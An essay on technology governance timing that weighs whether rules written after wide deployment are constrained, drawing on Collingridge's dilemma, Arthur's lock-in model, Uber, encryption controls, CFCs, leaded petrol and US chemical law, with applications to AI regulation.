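# Governing AI before or after deployment: whether a late start constrains the rules

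## The claim, its premises and the dilemma of control

A common claim in technology policy is that governments, standards bodies and companies have less choice over the rules for a technology if they wait until millions of people depend on it, rather than writing them before release or during early trials. By then, the argument goes, companies have invested in the product, customers have built habits and other systems around it, and lawmakers treat its presence as normal, so the rules they write make only minor changes to it. In debates about artificial intelligence, people who make this claim usually recommend writing the rules now, before the next capability is in use.

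Leaded petrol went on wide sale in the United States in the 1920s. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts at a one-day "trial" of the fuel in 1925 warned that the lead was likely to damage health. Sales spread to the rest of the world anyway. The gradual phase-out began only in the 1970s, and Europe agreed on one in 1998. That delay fits the claim about late rules, but the case fits the recommendation less well, because the warnings came when the fuel was new and did not stop it.

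### Terms and timings

A capability is something a technology can do, whether or not anyone uses it yet. Deployment means putting a capability to real use. AI can be deployed in stages. A company may use a model internally, give selected customers access, release it to the public, or publish its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which lets others copy and run it. A rule can come early for one stage and late for another. Governance covers the laws, treaties, standards, company commitments and shared norms that limit how people build or use a technology.

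Neil Renic and Sarah Percy, who study when states regulate weapons, distinguish three timings, which an Oxford University seminar notice defines. Regulation *ex ante* comes before anyone has used the weapon in battle, regulation *in media res* while it is new and in limited use, and regulation *post facto* after wide use over a sustained period. The same division works for other technologies. Early rules are those set before a capability is in use, and late rules are those set after it is in wide use.

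Rules written ten years and ten weeks before a technology is deployed both count as "before use", but the people writing them know very different amounts about it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, Renic argues that campaigners have the best chance of winning a ban when a battle-ready weapon seems imminent, because governments dismiss more distant ones.

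### Five premises

The claim that late rules are constrained and the recommendation to write rules early are different conclusions, and they need different support. Taken together, the argument has five premises:

1. Deployment raises the cost of changing a technology (the cost premise).
2. Rules written afterwards take the deployed product as their baseline, the state of affairs that counts as normal, so that anyone who wants to depart from it must justify the departure (the baseline premise).
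3. Governors, meaning whoever writes the rules, know enough before deployment to write useful ones (the foresight premise).
4. Early rules keep their force when the capability arrives (the staying-power premise).
5. Early rules do not do comparable damage by fixing wrong assumptions in place (the low-damage premise).

The cost and baseline premises are enough to support the claim that late rules are constrained, and they do so in different ways. A regulator who could once have asked for a different design at little expense must now account for existing factories, contracts and customers. Even where a change would be cheap, the regulator may give an existing product the benefit of the doubt but not a new one. This does not make a late rule mistaken, because a weak rule may be the best one left given what has already been built. The complaint is that better rules are no longer available.

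The claim that early rules are better is a comparison, and it needs all five premises. Suppose, for illustration, that the ideal rule for some technology would prevent 100 units of harm, and that the same rule written late, after companies have invested and the baseline favors them, would prevent 60. The late start then constrains the rule by 40 units. But an early rule might prevent only 30 if governors guess wrong about where the harm will come from, or 10 if they guess right and companies drop the rule once the capability becomes profitable. If it locks out a safer design that nobody had yet thought of, it could do more harm than good. The early rule is better only if it prevents more than 60 units, and the 40 units lost by waiting don't show whether it will. Someone can therefore accept that late rules are constrained and still oppose early ones.

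Arguments for early action often overlook this gap. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI governance to pandemic response. Lockdowns and border closures work far better, and so are easier to justify, before a disease has spread past containment, even though information is incomplete at that point. The case for strong intervention in AI might likewise weaken with time. This analogy supports the cost premise well and adds that delay can make an intervention less effective as well as more costly. But a government that closes a border already knows roughly what an infectious disease does, so the analogy assumes foresight that AI regulators may lack. By contrast, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, mentions early attempts to regulate cyber activities as examples of over-extension, a kind of failure that the low-damage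 premise rules out.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known treatment of the problem is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at once, a problem he called the dilemma of control. Early on, people could change the technology but do not know enough to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) quotes this passage and sets out the argument behind it.

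One of Collingridge's cases is the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in the petrol, the dependence on a fuel that would run out, or the effects on social life. By the time he wrote, people knew about these problems but could do little about them.

The parliamentary record from that year shows some of what governors did notice. In July 1908 the House of Lords debated motor traffic, and one speaker dwelt on dust (Hansard, 1908). A Royal Commission had found that dust was undoubtedly a nuisance and named three ways to reduce it: altering the structure of cars, treating the roads, or regulating speed. These were sensible proposals about a real harm, but a thorough motor car law of 1908 might well have solved the dust problem without addressing exhaust.

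Of the five premises, Collingridge accepts the cost premise and denies the foresight premise. Anyone who cites him as an authority for regulating early is leaving out half of his argument, which is that early regulators will not know what to regulate.

Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless. Croy reconstructs the dilemma as a choice between two strategies. People can try to predict a technology's consequences early, which fails because the predictions are unreliable, or they can react to consequences as they unfold, which fails because the technology has become rigid. Escaping the dilemma requires showing that at least one of these failures is avoidable. Croy notes that most attempts focused on prediction, for instance with Bayesian decision theory, which assigns probabilities to possible outcomes and picks the option with the best expected result. Collingridge thought this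 approach was bound to fail. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people always work with fallible guesses, and he thought that with a really new technology they cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone weigh them. He therefore tried to show that the rigidity could be avoided.

His remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision highly "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and cheaply. He treated this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. He also admitted that flexibility usually means giving something up.

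*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) goes through his case studies, which show more clearly what it means giving up. He looked at nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and identified four warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Many small units keep more options open than a few huge ones, but lose some economies of scale. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle, in which energy planners forecast generous growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand grows, so the forecast looks sound, even though the new power stations helped create that demand.

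Genus and Stirling reviewed the literature on responsible innovation, a movement in research policy that tries to bring public values into science and engineering at an early stage. Their main finding is that writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage only thinly with Collingridge's arguments. Some discuss corrigibility, but they mostly leave out his remedies for competition, dogmatic experts and excessive scale. The finding may not hold for writing on AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), for example, notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names two ways out, which are to keep regulation flexible or to predict as early as possible the futures a technology might bring. Collingridge's own answer was close to the first, and he rejected the second.

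Croy thinks Collingridge's remedy, keeping technologies correctable, still depends on prediction. Flexibility costs money, so a developer must decide how much of it to buy and where, and that depends on which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it. Under complete ignorance, there is no more reason to choose the correctable path than any other. But Croy thinks ignorance is rarely complete. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. He would therefore keep some correctable options among the alternatives under development, without requiring every technology to be correctable. This seems the better position, though it makes the dilemma less clear-cut, because the premise that we cannot foresee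 a technology's effects becomes a matter of degree that has to be judged separately for each technology.

"Early" and "late" are matters of degree too. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge is not very specific about either word. They find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, about knowledge, and about who has the power to act, and they doubt that any of them still describes how research and industry work. Leaded petrol fits the assumption about time poorly. Nobody could have foreseen the problem in 1908, but by 1925 experts were warning of it while the product was still new, so for a while people knew about the problem and still had a chance to act.

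### How the dilemma has eased in practice

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, looks for such overlaps in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which draws on about forty years of experience with environmental, health and safety risks. For each case, he asks whether people understood the risk and its causes, and whether they had the legal, political and technical means to act. He argues that the dilemma is false in its starkest form, because industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks, but that a milder form is real and common.

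The dilemma of control eases most often when the technology is new but the way it does harm is old. A novel engine or factory process still gives off known pollutants, which chemists can trace and existing kinds of law can limit. Most of the successes are of this sort. The rules do come, though they tend to come late. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", Parson writes, and only then start cleaning them up. Advocates of control often lose the first round or two, but their position improves as a growing fleet makes the harm harder to dismiss and years of argument over what is feasible push engineers towards cheaper controls. This complicates the cost premise, because wide use builds up the evidence and engineering for a rule as well as the interests against it. Parson adds that the pattern counts as success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse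 or irreversible loss.

Nuclear power and civil aviation eased the dilemma differently. Nobody could calculate the chance of a rare disaster in such complex systems with much confidence. But operators could build redundant safeguards into equipment, training and procedure, because the risk was concentrated in relatively few facilities or in highly standardised designs, competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone agreed that the worst outcomes were dreadful. Parson counts nuclear power a success, though Collingridge had thought it the clearest case of his dilemma. Parson compares Chernobyl, which killed about 35 people soon afterwards and was projected to cause some 4,000 later cancer deaths, with coal-fired power in the United States, which by one estimate caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. He concedes that a few decades may be too short a record for judging rare catastrophes,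 and that long-lived waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain unsolved problems.

Risks from research itself have also proved easier to control, because public funders can attach conditions or stop the work. In the early 1970s, biologists halted some of the first experiments that recombined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Nothing terrible happened, which Parson allows may have been due to good management or luck.

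Artificial intelligence has few of these advantages. By his account, risk control has gone worst where scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm after the product was already everywhere (chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer), where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology (smartphones and driving), and where the technology is so loosely bounded that it is hard to define in law. He puts AI in the third group. General-purpose AI also belongs in the second, because its effects depend on what people choose to do with it.

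For such cases, Parson recommends acting early under uncertainty, with controls that officials can tighten, loosen or redraw as they learn, and with more authority for technically expert bodies. He accepts some loss of democratic accountability. In effect, he applies Collingridge's remedy to the rule instead of the technology. The case for acting early then depends somewhat less on the foresight and low-damage premises, since officials can correct a rule based on a wrong guess. But it depends more on staying power, because officials who can easily loosen a rule after learning something can also easily loosen it under pressure.

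### Whether law lags at all

In the discussion so far, law lags behind technology, as it does in much current writing. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI that acts in the physical world.

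In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that governments helped to make the technology they now say took them by surprise. They reject what the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the law-lag narrative, the story that law falls behind technology, which goes back at least to the economist Thorstein Veblen in the early twentieth century. In their account, policy had been promoting AI for years before ChatGPT appeared. Since at least 2017 states have published AI strategies meant to move research into commercial use. Britain gave tax breaks to AI companies. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. The main stated aim of the European Union's draft AI Act was for people to feel confident enough to embrace AI, and its original scope left out general-purpose systems.

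There is good evidence that governments promoted AI and chose light rules for it, but less evidence on how far public support shaped the particular systems that companies released. The cost premise is unaffected, because a government that encouraged a technology's spread still faces the same sunk investment and dependent users, and has also staked its own reputation on the technology.

The objection does change the baseline premise, because every new technology arrives under existing law. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked ChatGPT in 2023 using powers older than the product. Parson describes a general American default that allows research and new uses unless someone can show a strong, established public interest against them. Even people who write early rules have to argue against this default, which already leans towards permission. The difference between early and late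 rules is therefore smaller than it would be if early rules were written with no law in place.

### Usefulness as a rival explanation

The claim about late rules is hard to test because people adopt a technology widely when it is useful, and they resist limits on it for the same reason. Wide deployment and weak rules would therefore occur together even if timing made no difference. A historian who compares twenty technologies and finds that the most widespread ones got the weakest rules may have measured only how much people wanted each technology.

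The same confusion makes early rules look more effective than they are. A ban is easy to get and keep when few people want what it forbids. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, one of the few successful bans adopted before battlefield use, covered a weapon that states thought had limited military value. Renic favours early rules for autonomous weapons, but grants in his ICRC post that the weapons' military benefits may be great enough to defeat attempts at control, whatever the timing.

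A researcher also cannot isolate the effect of timing just by controlling for usefulness. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms are diffuse, delayed and shared. The people who stand to gain are mostly hypothetical before deployment, but afterwards they are customers, employees and shareholders who know what they would lose under a rule. Deployment helps turn usefulness into political resistance, so a study that removed every effect of usefulness would also remove some of the effect of timing.

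Some comparisons better separate the effect of timing from the effect of usefulness. Civil aviation is very useful and tightly regulated, which shows that usefulness alone does not produce weak rules. Comparing two jurisdictions that regulate the same product at different dates is a fairer test than comparing two different products, provided that both jurisdictions benefit about equally from the product. The most informative comparison is within a single law that sets separate terms for old and new versions of the same thing. Old and new power stations supply the same electricity, so if the law sets looser rules for old ones, the usefulness of electricity cannot be the reason.

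## How deployment raises the cost of changing course

Deployment can make a technology hard to change in several ways, and a rule that addresses one of them may do nothing about the others. The one economists have studied most is increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Owners of a popular machine can easily find spare parts, compatible equipment and people who know how to work it, and its makers learn from experience how to improve it. Where this effect is strong, a rival that could have won at the start may never catch on, even if it is just as good.

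### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of this process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose one at a time, when their old machine wears out, so they cannot wait to see which technology wins. Each person picks the technology that is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. A technology's worth to them is a fixed amount that reflects their taste, plus a bonus for each person who has already adopted it. Half of the people prefer A by taste and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

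Suppose that each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value, and that everyone values their natural favourite at 2 more than the alternative. Someone who prefers B will choose A only if A leads by more than 20 adopters, because only then does A's added value outweigh their preference. Until then people follow their own tastes, and the lead rises and falls as if decided by coin tosses. Eventually one technology leads by more than 20, and from then on every newcomer chooses it, whatever their taste. Arthur calls this lock-in. With these numbers it takes about 400 adopters on average, and an early lead of 10 gives A about three chances in four of winning.

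Now suppose a government wants people to choose B, perhaps because it is safer, and offers to pay them. The table shows how much a newcomer would need at different stages. (Strictly, each payment must be slightly larger, since these amounts leave the person indifferent.)

| A's lead over B | Payment to someone who prefers B | Payment to someone who prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 |
| 10 | none | 3 |
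| 50 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 |

When A leads by 100, its bonus is 10 larger than B's. Someone who prefers B by 2 is therefore 8 better off with A, so it takes a payment of 8 to get that person to choose B.

The government also has to pay more people if it starts late. If A and B are tied, it pays only those who prefer A, and only until B leads by 21, after which everyone chooses B without payment. The total cost is about 10. If A already leads by 100, the government must keep paying through 121 adoptions, at a total cost of about 525. Waiting makes the policy about fifty times as expensive, even without counting the people who already own A, who never switch in the model.

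Small interventions also stop working once the lead is large. At a lead of 100, a payment of 5 changes nobody's choice. Arthur points out that small subsidies will not revive a technology that the market has excluded, while large ones will swing the whole market and drive out the dominant technology. A regulator who starts late may find that no moderate compromise has any effect.

The model offers less support for having governments pick the winner early. When a technology improves with use, its early performance is a poor guide to its potential. Arthur's example is the steam car. Petrol cars seem to have gained their decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. He cites later engineering studies suggesting that steam might have been the better choice if manufacturers had developed it as fully. An official in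 1897 could have tipped the market easily but would have had little idea which way to tip it. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, but here one can calculate how much is lost by waiting.

Not every technology behaves like this. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, so it tends to share the market with other sources of electricity, and modest subsidies continue to have an effect. Even where returns do increase, the gains from experience may run out before one technology drives out the other.

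### How often lock-in does harm

Sony's Betamax video recorder lost to VHS even though it had looked like a good candidate for lock-in. It went on sale in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for about two years, and people had good reason to buy the format their friends and the rental shops used. VHS recorders reached American shops in the summer of 1977. Their larger cassettes held more tape and so recorded for longer, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

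In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis use this case to argue that markets rarely get stuck with a technology that people know to be worse. Arthur assumed that nobody owns either technology, but in practice somebody often does. The owner of a product with better long-run prospects can afford to lose money on early customers and recover it from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with one of Arthur's payoff tables, treating it as a choice by firms between two locations. If 100 firms will eventually settle, the landowner at the better site can profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract them, while the landowner at the worse site can spend only up to 1,450.

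Liebowitz and Margolis also think that writers on the subject confuse three different situations. An old choice may bind people today without doing any harm. It may prove to be a mistake that nobody could have recognised at the time. Or it may be a mistake that persists even though people could have avoided it with what they knew, or could profitably correct it now. Only the third would show that the market had failed, and they say that nobody has convincingly documented a case. They dispute even the most famous candidate, the QWERTY keyboard, which Arthur called "manifestly inefficient for modern touch-typing".

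This objection doesn't refute the premise that deployment makes changing course more costly, because that premise doesn't require the market to have failed. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people make lasting choices which they later regret and which are expensive to undo. Collingridge's motor car is one such case. The objection is stronger against the complaint about late rules. If switching would cost more than it gained, a late rule that leaves the technology in place is the right rule. If nobody could have known better at the start, an early rule would probably have repeated the mistake.

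But their faith in markets depends on someone being able to profit from the better path. A company can sell a longer-playing recorder to people who want one, but a company with a cleaner engine can't charge everyone who breathes the air, so it has much less to spend on winning early customers. Many regulations exist because of harms to bystanders like these, which markets mostly can't correct by rewarding the better product.

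### Users as a political force

The political scientist Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that a bad choice is even harder to escape in politics than in markets. Pierson grants that the argument of Liebowitz and Margolis has considerable merit for firms choosing products. A firm that sticks with a bad product loses customers to competitors, and investors will back a product that pays off only in the long run. Both pressures are weaker in public policy. Voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, and politicians have little reason to look past the next election. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to tackle the long-term finances of Social Security. Stockman reportedly replied that he didn't want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A politician who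 makes people give up a familiar technology faces the same calculation, since the burdens of switching come at once and a successor gets the credit for the benefits.

Pierson writes mainly about institutions and policies, so his argument applies to early rules as much as to products. Companies and officials build their routines around a rule, and the people who wrote it often deliberately made it hard to repeal. Both should help early rules last, whether they are good or bad.

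Some companies have made political entrenchment a strategy. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the law professors Barry and Pollman (2016) use the title phrase for going into a business whose plan relies heavily on getting the law changed. Their main example is Uber, which launched its ride-hailing service in cities where taxi law seemed to forbid it or was at best unclear. It reportedly ignored an order to stop in San Francisco, its first city. It also sold rides at a loss in order to grow, with what journalists described as the aim of becoming "too big to ban". In San Francisco and Los Angeles, it cut fares by 25 per cent and paid drivers the difference.

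Barry and Pollman describe two attempts by officials to restrain Uber. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered the company to stop operating, Uber sent its users there the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote to him within days. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In New York in 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limits on the company's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and then directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

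In Arthur's model, a technology's existing users matter only because they make it more attractive to the next customer. Uber's users also put pressure on the people writing the rules. Barry and Pollman think the strategy suits businesses that can add customers quickly, communicate with them easily and appeal to rich and poor alike. An app has all of these advantages, unlike a chemical works, which has hardly any.

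The strategy often worked, but not always. *Uber Über Regulation?* found that regulators approved ride-hailing companies in 77.5 per cent of the 40 largest American cities. *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy* describes how Uber failed to win acceptance in the Netherlands for UberPop, its most controversial service. New York's defeat was temporary, because in August 2018 the city council froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars, although it left existing cars on the road.

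Political pressure from users is also hard to separate from a service's usefulness. Many New Yorkers presumably objected to the mayor's plan because they liked the service, and a regulator should take that into account. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), a reply to Pollman and Barry, argues that these companies' conduct offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. Taxi owners, moreover, had been entrenched for decades, protected by scarce licences and friends in city government, yet they lost ground once a newcomer had built a larger constituency.

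### Losing the means of control

Sometimes a government is still willing to act but has lost control of the technology. Until the 1970s the US Department of Defense made and used encryption, and hardly anyone else in the country needed it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes how that changed. Academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key, and businesses that had begun to send data between computers wanted to protect it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, feared that encryption would spread abroad and tried to contain it. For about two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions. Companies generally could not export strong ones unless they built in a spare key that the authorities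 could obtain.

American law did not limit the use of encryption within the United States. But the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the government used export controls to influence the domestic market as well, because most companies did not want to make separate versions for American and foreign customers. This gave the controls a wide reach as long as American companies supplied most of the products people wanted.

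By the end of the 1990s foreigners had plenty of other suppliers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University gathered information on 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). The researchers testified to Congress about their findings that June, and the university's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the work as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls. The government had already relaxed some of them in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it listed as terrorist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The new rules came out in January 2000, and *The Export of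 Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the industry saw them as a victory. The old controls did not return after the attacks of September 2001, and Diffie and Landau titled a later article *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

Foreign availability was one cause among several. Vermeer also credits new legislation, court rulings based on the right to free speech, and a 1996 National Academies report that concluded wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. New America, a think tank, stresses a long campaign by industry groups, privacy advocates and technical experts. These causes reinforced one another. Foreign competition gave American companies grounds to complain of lost sales, and a control that costs domestic firms money is hard to defend when the people it targets can buy from foreign suppliers.

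Vermeer thinks the controls very probably limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, but that motivated users, who may have worried the security agencies most, could still get it. To satisfy the export rules, engineers also wrote deliberately weak options into technical standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice.

The government had controls on encryption before it became a mass-market product, and those controls became much less effective as encryption spread. This is good evidence that deployment makes control harder, but it does not show that starting early avoids the problem.

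### Two late successes

Governments have also removed products that were in use almost everywhere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators from about 1930, and later in air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, at first aiming only to halve consumption of the main CFCs, but they soon strengthened it. Richer countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, 22 years after the warning, and the rest of the world did so by 2010, 36 years after it.

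Meanwhile, a hole had begun to open in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. British scientists reported it in 1985. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists do not expect ozone there to return to its 1980 level until about the 2060s.

Switching from CFCs turned out to be cheaper than industry had feared. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. The same companies could develop and sell the substitutes, so a ban threatened one of their products and created a market for another. Aerosol makers already had cheap alternatives. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Most households could keep their old refrigerator until it wore out, then replace it with one that used a substitute. One family of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons,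 proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

Refiners began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking, and it spread despite experts' warnings in 1925. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the first sale. For much of that time, children in cities took in lead from exhaust fumes and dust, and lead harms the developing brain. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because petrol contained less lead, though food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans.

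The catalytic converter did much to break the deadlock in the United States. Carmakers fitted it to most new American cars from the 1975 model year to meet limits on other pollutants, and leaded petrol ruins it. Filling stations therefore had to stock unleaded fuel, and every new car added to the demand for it. Increasing returns, which had favoured leaded petrol, now favoured unleaded. Drivers of older cars, whose numbers were falling, could still buy leaded fuel. Refiners had to find other ways to prevent engine knock, but the technology existed, and in the 1980s the government reduced the expense by letting refineries trade their lead allowances.

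So widespread use did not make change impossible in either case. Parson observes that wide use also builds up the evidence for a rule. That fits ozone well, since the discovery of the hole strengthened the argument for tightening the treaty. It fits leaded petrol less well, because people knew lead was poisonous long before 1923, and for decades that knowledge did not lead to a phase-out.

### When entrenchment is strong

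A government can more easily end the use of a technology when users need a continuing supply. Cars burn their fuel and leaky cooling systems need refilling, so closing a few factories will eventually end the use of a particular fuel or coolant. An encryption program keeps working without its maker, and anyone who has a copy can make more. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

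How hard it is to change course depends as much on the substitute as on the product it replaces. Change is easier when the substitute works with what people already own, or when they can wait until their equipment wears out, and when the companies that would lose the old market can sell into the new one. It is harder when everyone has to switch together, as Arthur's model suggests. Railways with different track gauges face this problem because a gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its neighbours use it, as the economic history survey *Path Dependence* notes.

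Political resistance to a rule depends on who would notice it. Few people cared which gas was in their refrigerator, so DuPont could not have rallied them to defend CFCs. Uber's passengers would have noticed longer waits the evening a rule took effect, and the company could reach all of them through their phones to ask them to write to the mayor.

A technology that is easy to replace can still do lasting damage. Rich countries gave up CFCs within nine years of signing the Montreal Protocol, but the ozone layer will take most of this century to recover. Whether a late rule is good enough therefore depends on how long the harm would last, as well as how much it would cost to switch.

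## How late rules take existing products as their baseline

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new coal-fired power stations to meet federal emissions limits, but mostly exempted existing stations unless their owners modified them. Exempting existing products or practices from a new rule, or holding them to a weaker one, is called grandfathering. Transitional clauses in the European Union's AI Act treat systems already on the market in a similar way.

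Legislators have several reasons to exempt existing products. The owner of an old power station, for example, built it lawfully and borrowed money expecting it to run for decades. Many people think it unfair to impose a loss on someone who followed the rules of the day, and investors may hold back if they expect governments to impose such losses often. Officials have limited time, and checking everything already on sale can be an enormous job. Companies with products on the market can also lobby for an exemption, which puts new competitors at a disadvantage.

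The cost premise explains some of the looser terms for old products. If adding a filter to an old plant costs three times as much as building one into a new plant, a regulator who weighs costs and benefits evenly will often ask less of the old plant. Looser terms therefore support the baseline premise only where cost doesn't account for them. The clearest sign of such a case is a difference in the burden of proof, where officials must prove that an old product is dangerous but a company must prove that a new one is safe.

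### Two sets of terms for chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 makes the treatment of old and new products fairly easy to compare, because one agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), applied different terms to old and new industrial chemicals. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when these reviews began in 1979. EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* acknowledges that they went onto the official inventory without anyone considering whether they were hazardous. Some people called this a "new chemical bias", because EPA might restrict a new substance while a similar old one stayed on sale.

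The burden of proof also differed. If EPA lacked information about a new chemical and thought it "may present" an unreasonable risk, it could restrict the chemical until the company supplied test results. To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to show that it "presents or will present" such a risk and choose the least burdensome remedy that would work. Even to order a company to test an existing chemical, EPA had to make formal findings about its risk or the scale of exposure. The Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), an audit for Congress, found that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals. GAO later told Congress that EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals by 2009.

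Workload explains why the old chemicals were left unreviewed better than sunk investment does. Sunk investment is a poor explanation because an old chemical costs about as much to assess as a new one, and more people have probably been exposed to it. EPA reviewed more than 40,000 new chemicals between 1979 and 2005, and at that rate the old ones would have taken another 40 years. Even with that workload, Congress could have told EPA to start with the most widely used substances, and it didn't. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* recounts that industry and environmental groups both opposed the bill, which was stuck for years until Congress agreed to several compromises as it was adjourning in an election year. The makers of existing chemicals could take part in that bargaining, whereas many of the companies that would later invent new ones had nothing to defend yet.

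New chemicals got only somewhat more scrutiny. The act did not require companies to test them before notifying EPA, and GAO found that only about 15 per cent of notices included any health or safety data. EPA therefore predicted a chemical's toxicity from tests on others with similar molecules. In one study, its predictions of toxicity to rainbow trout were highly accurate, but its predictions of effects on algae growth were wrong about a quarter of the time. A company could also tell EPA that it planned to make a small amount of a chemical for one purpose, then make far more for another after the review, unless EPA had written a special rule to prevent it. EPA replied that its models were conservative and good enough to identify the chemicals that needed a closer look, about a fifth of the total.

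The 1976 act is good evidence that a late start changed the legal terms. It is weaker evidence that an early start made people safer, because EPA could stop a dangerous new chemical before anyone depended on it but often lacked the data to recognise one.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos was one of the five old chemicals, and EPA's attempt to ban it shows what the burden of proof meant. EPA began work in 1979 and reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it issued a rule banning most asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and to save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future.

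Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The ruling, the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), turned largely on the words "least burdensome". EPA had compared a complete ban with no further action. The judges said it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits at each step. They also objected to particular bans. The one on asbestos pipe would save about three lives, by EPA's own figures, at $43 million to $76 million each. (EPA had counted only lives saved up to 2000, which understated the benefits of banning something that causes cancer decades later.)

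Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that EPA hoped to prevent. Carmakers had already developed asbestos-free brakes for most new models, and banning asbestos in new cars' brakes seemed reasonable to the judges. But older cars had brakes designed around asbestos, and engineers EPA had commissioned warned that replacement parts made from other materials might not be as safe. If those parts led to enough fatal crashes, the ban could kill more people than it saved. Starting late created this problem, which would have existed whoever had the burden of proof.

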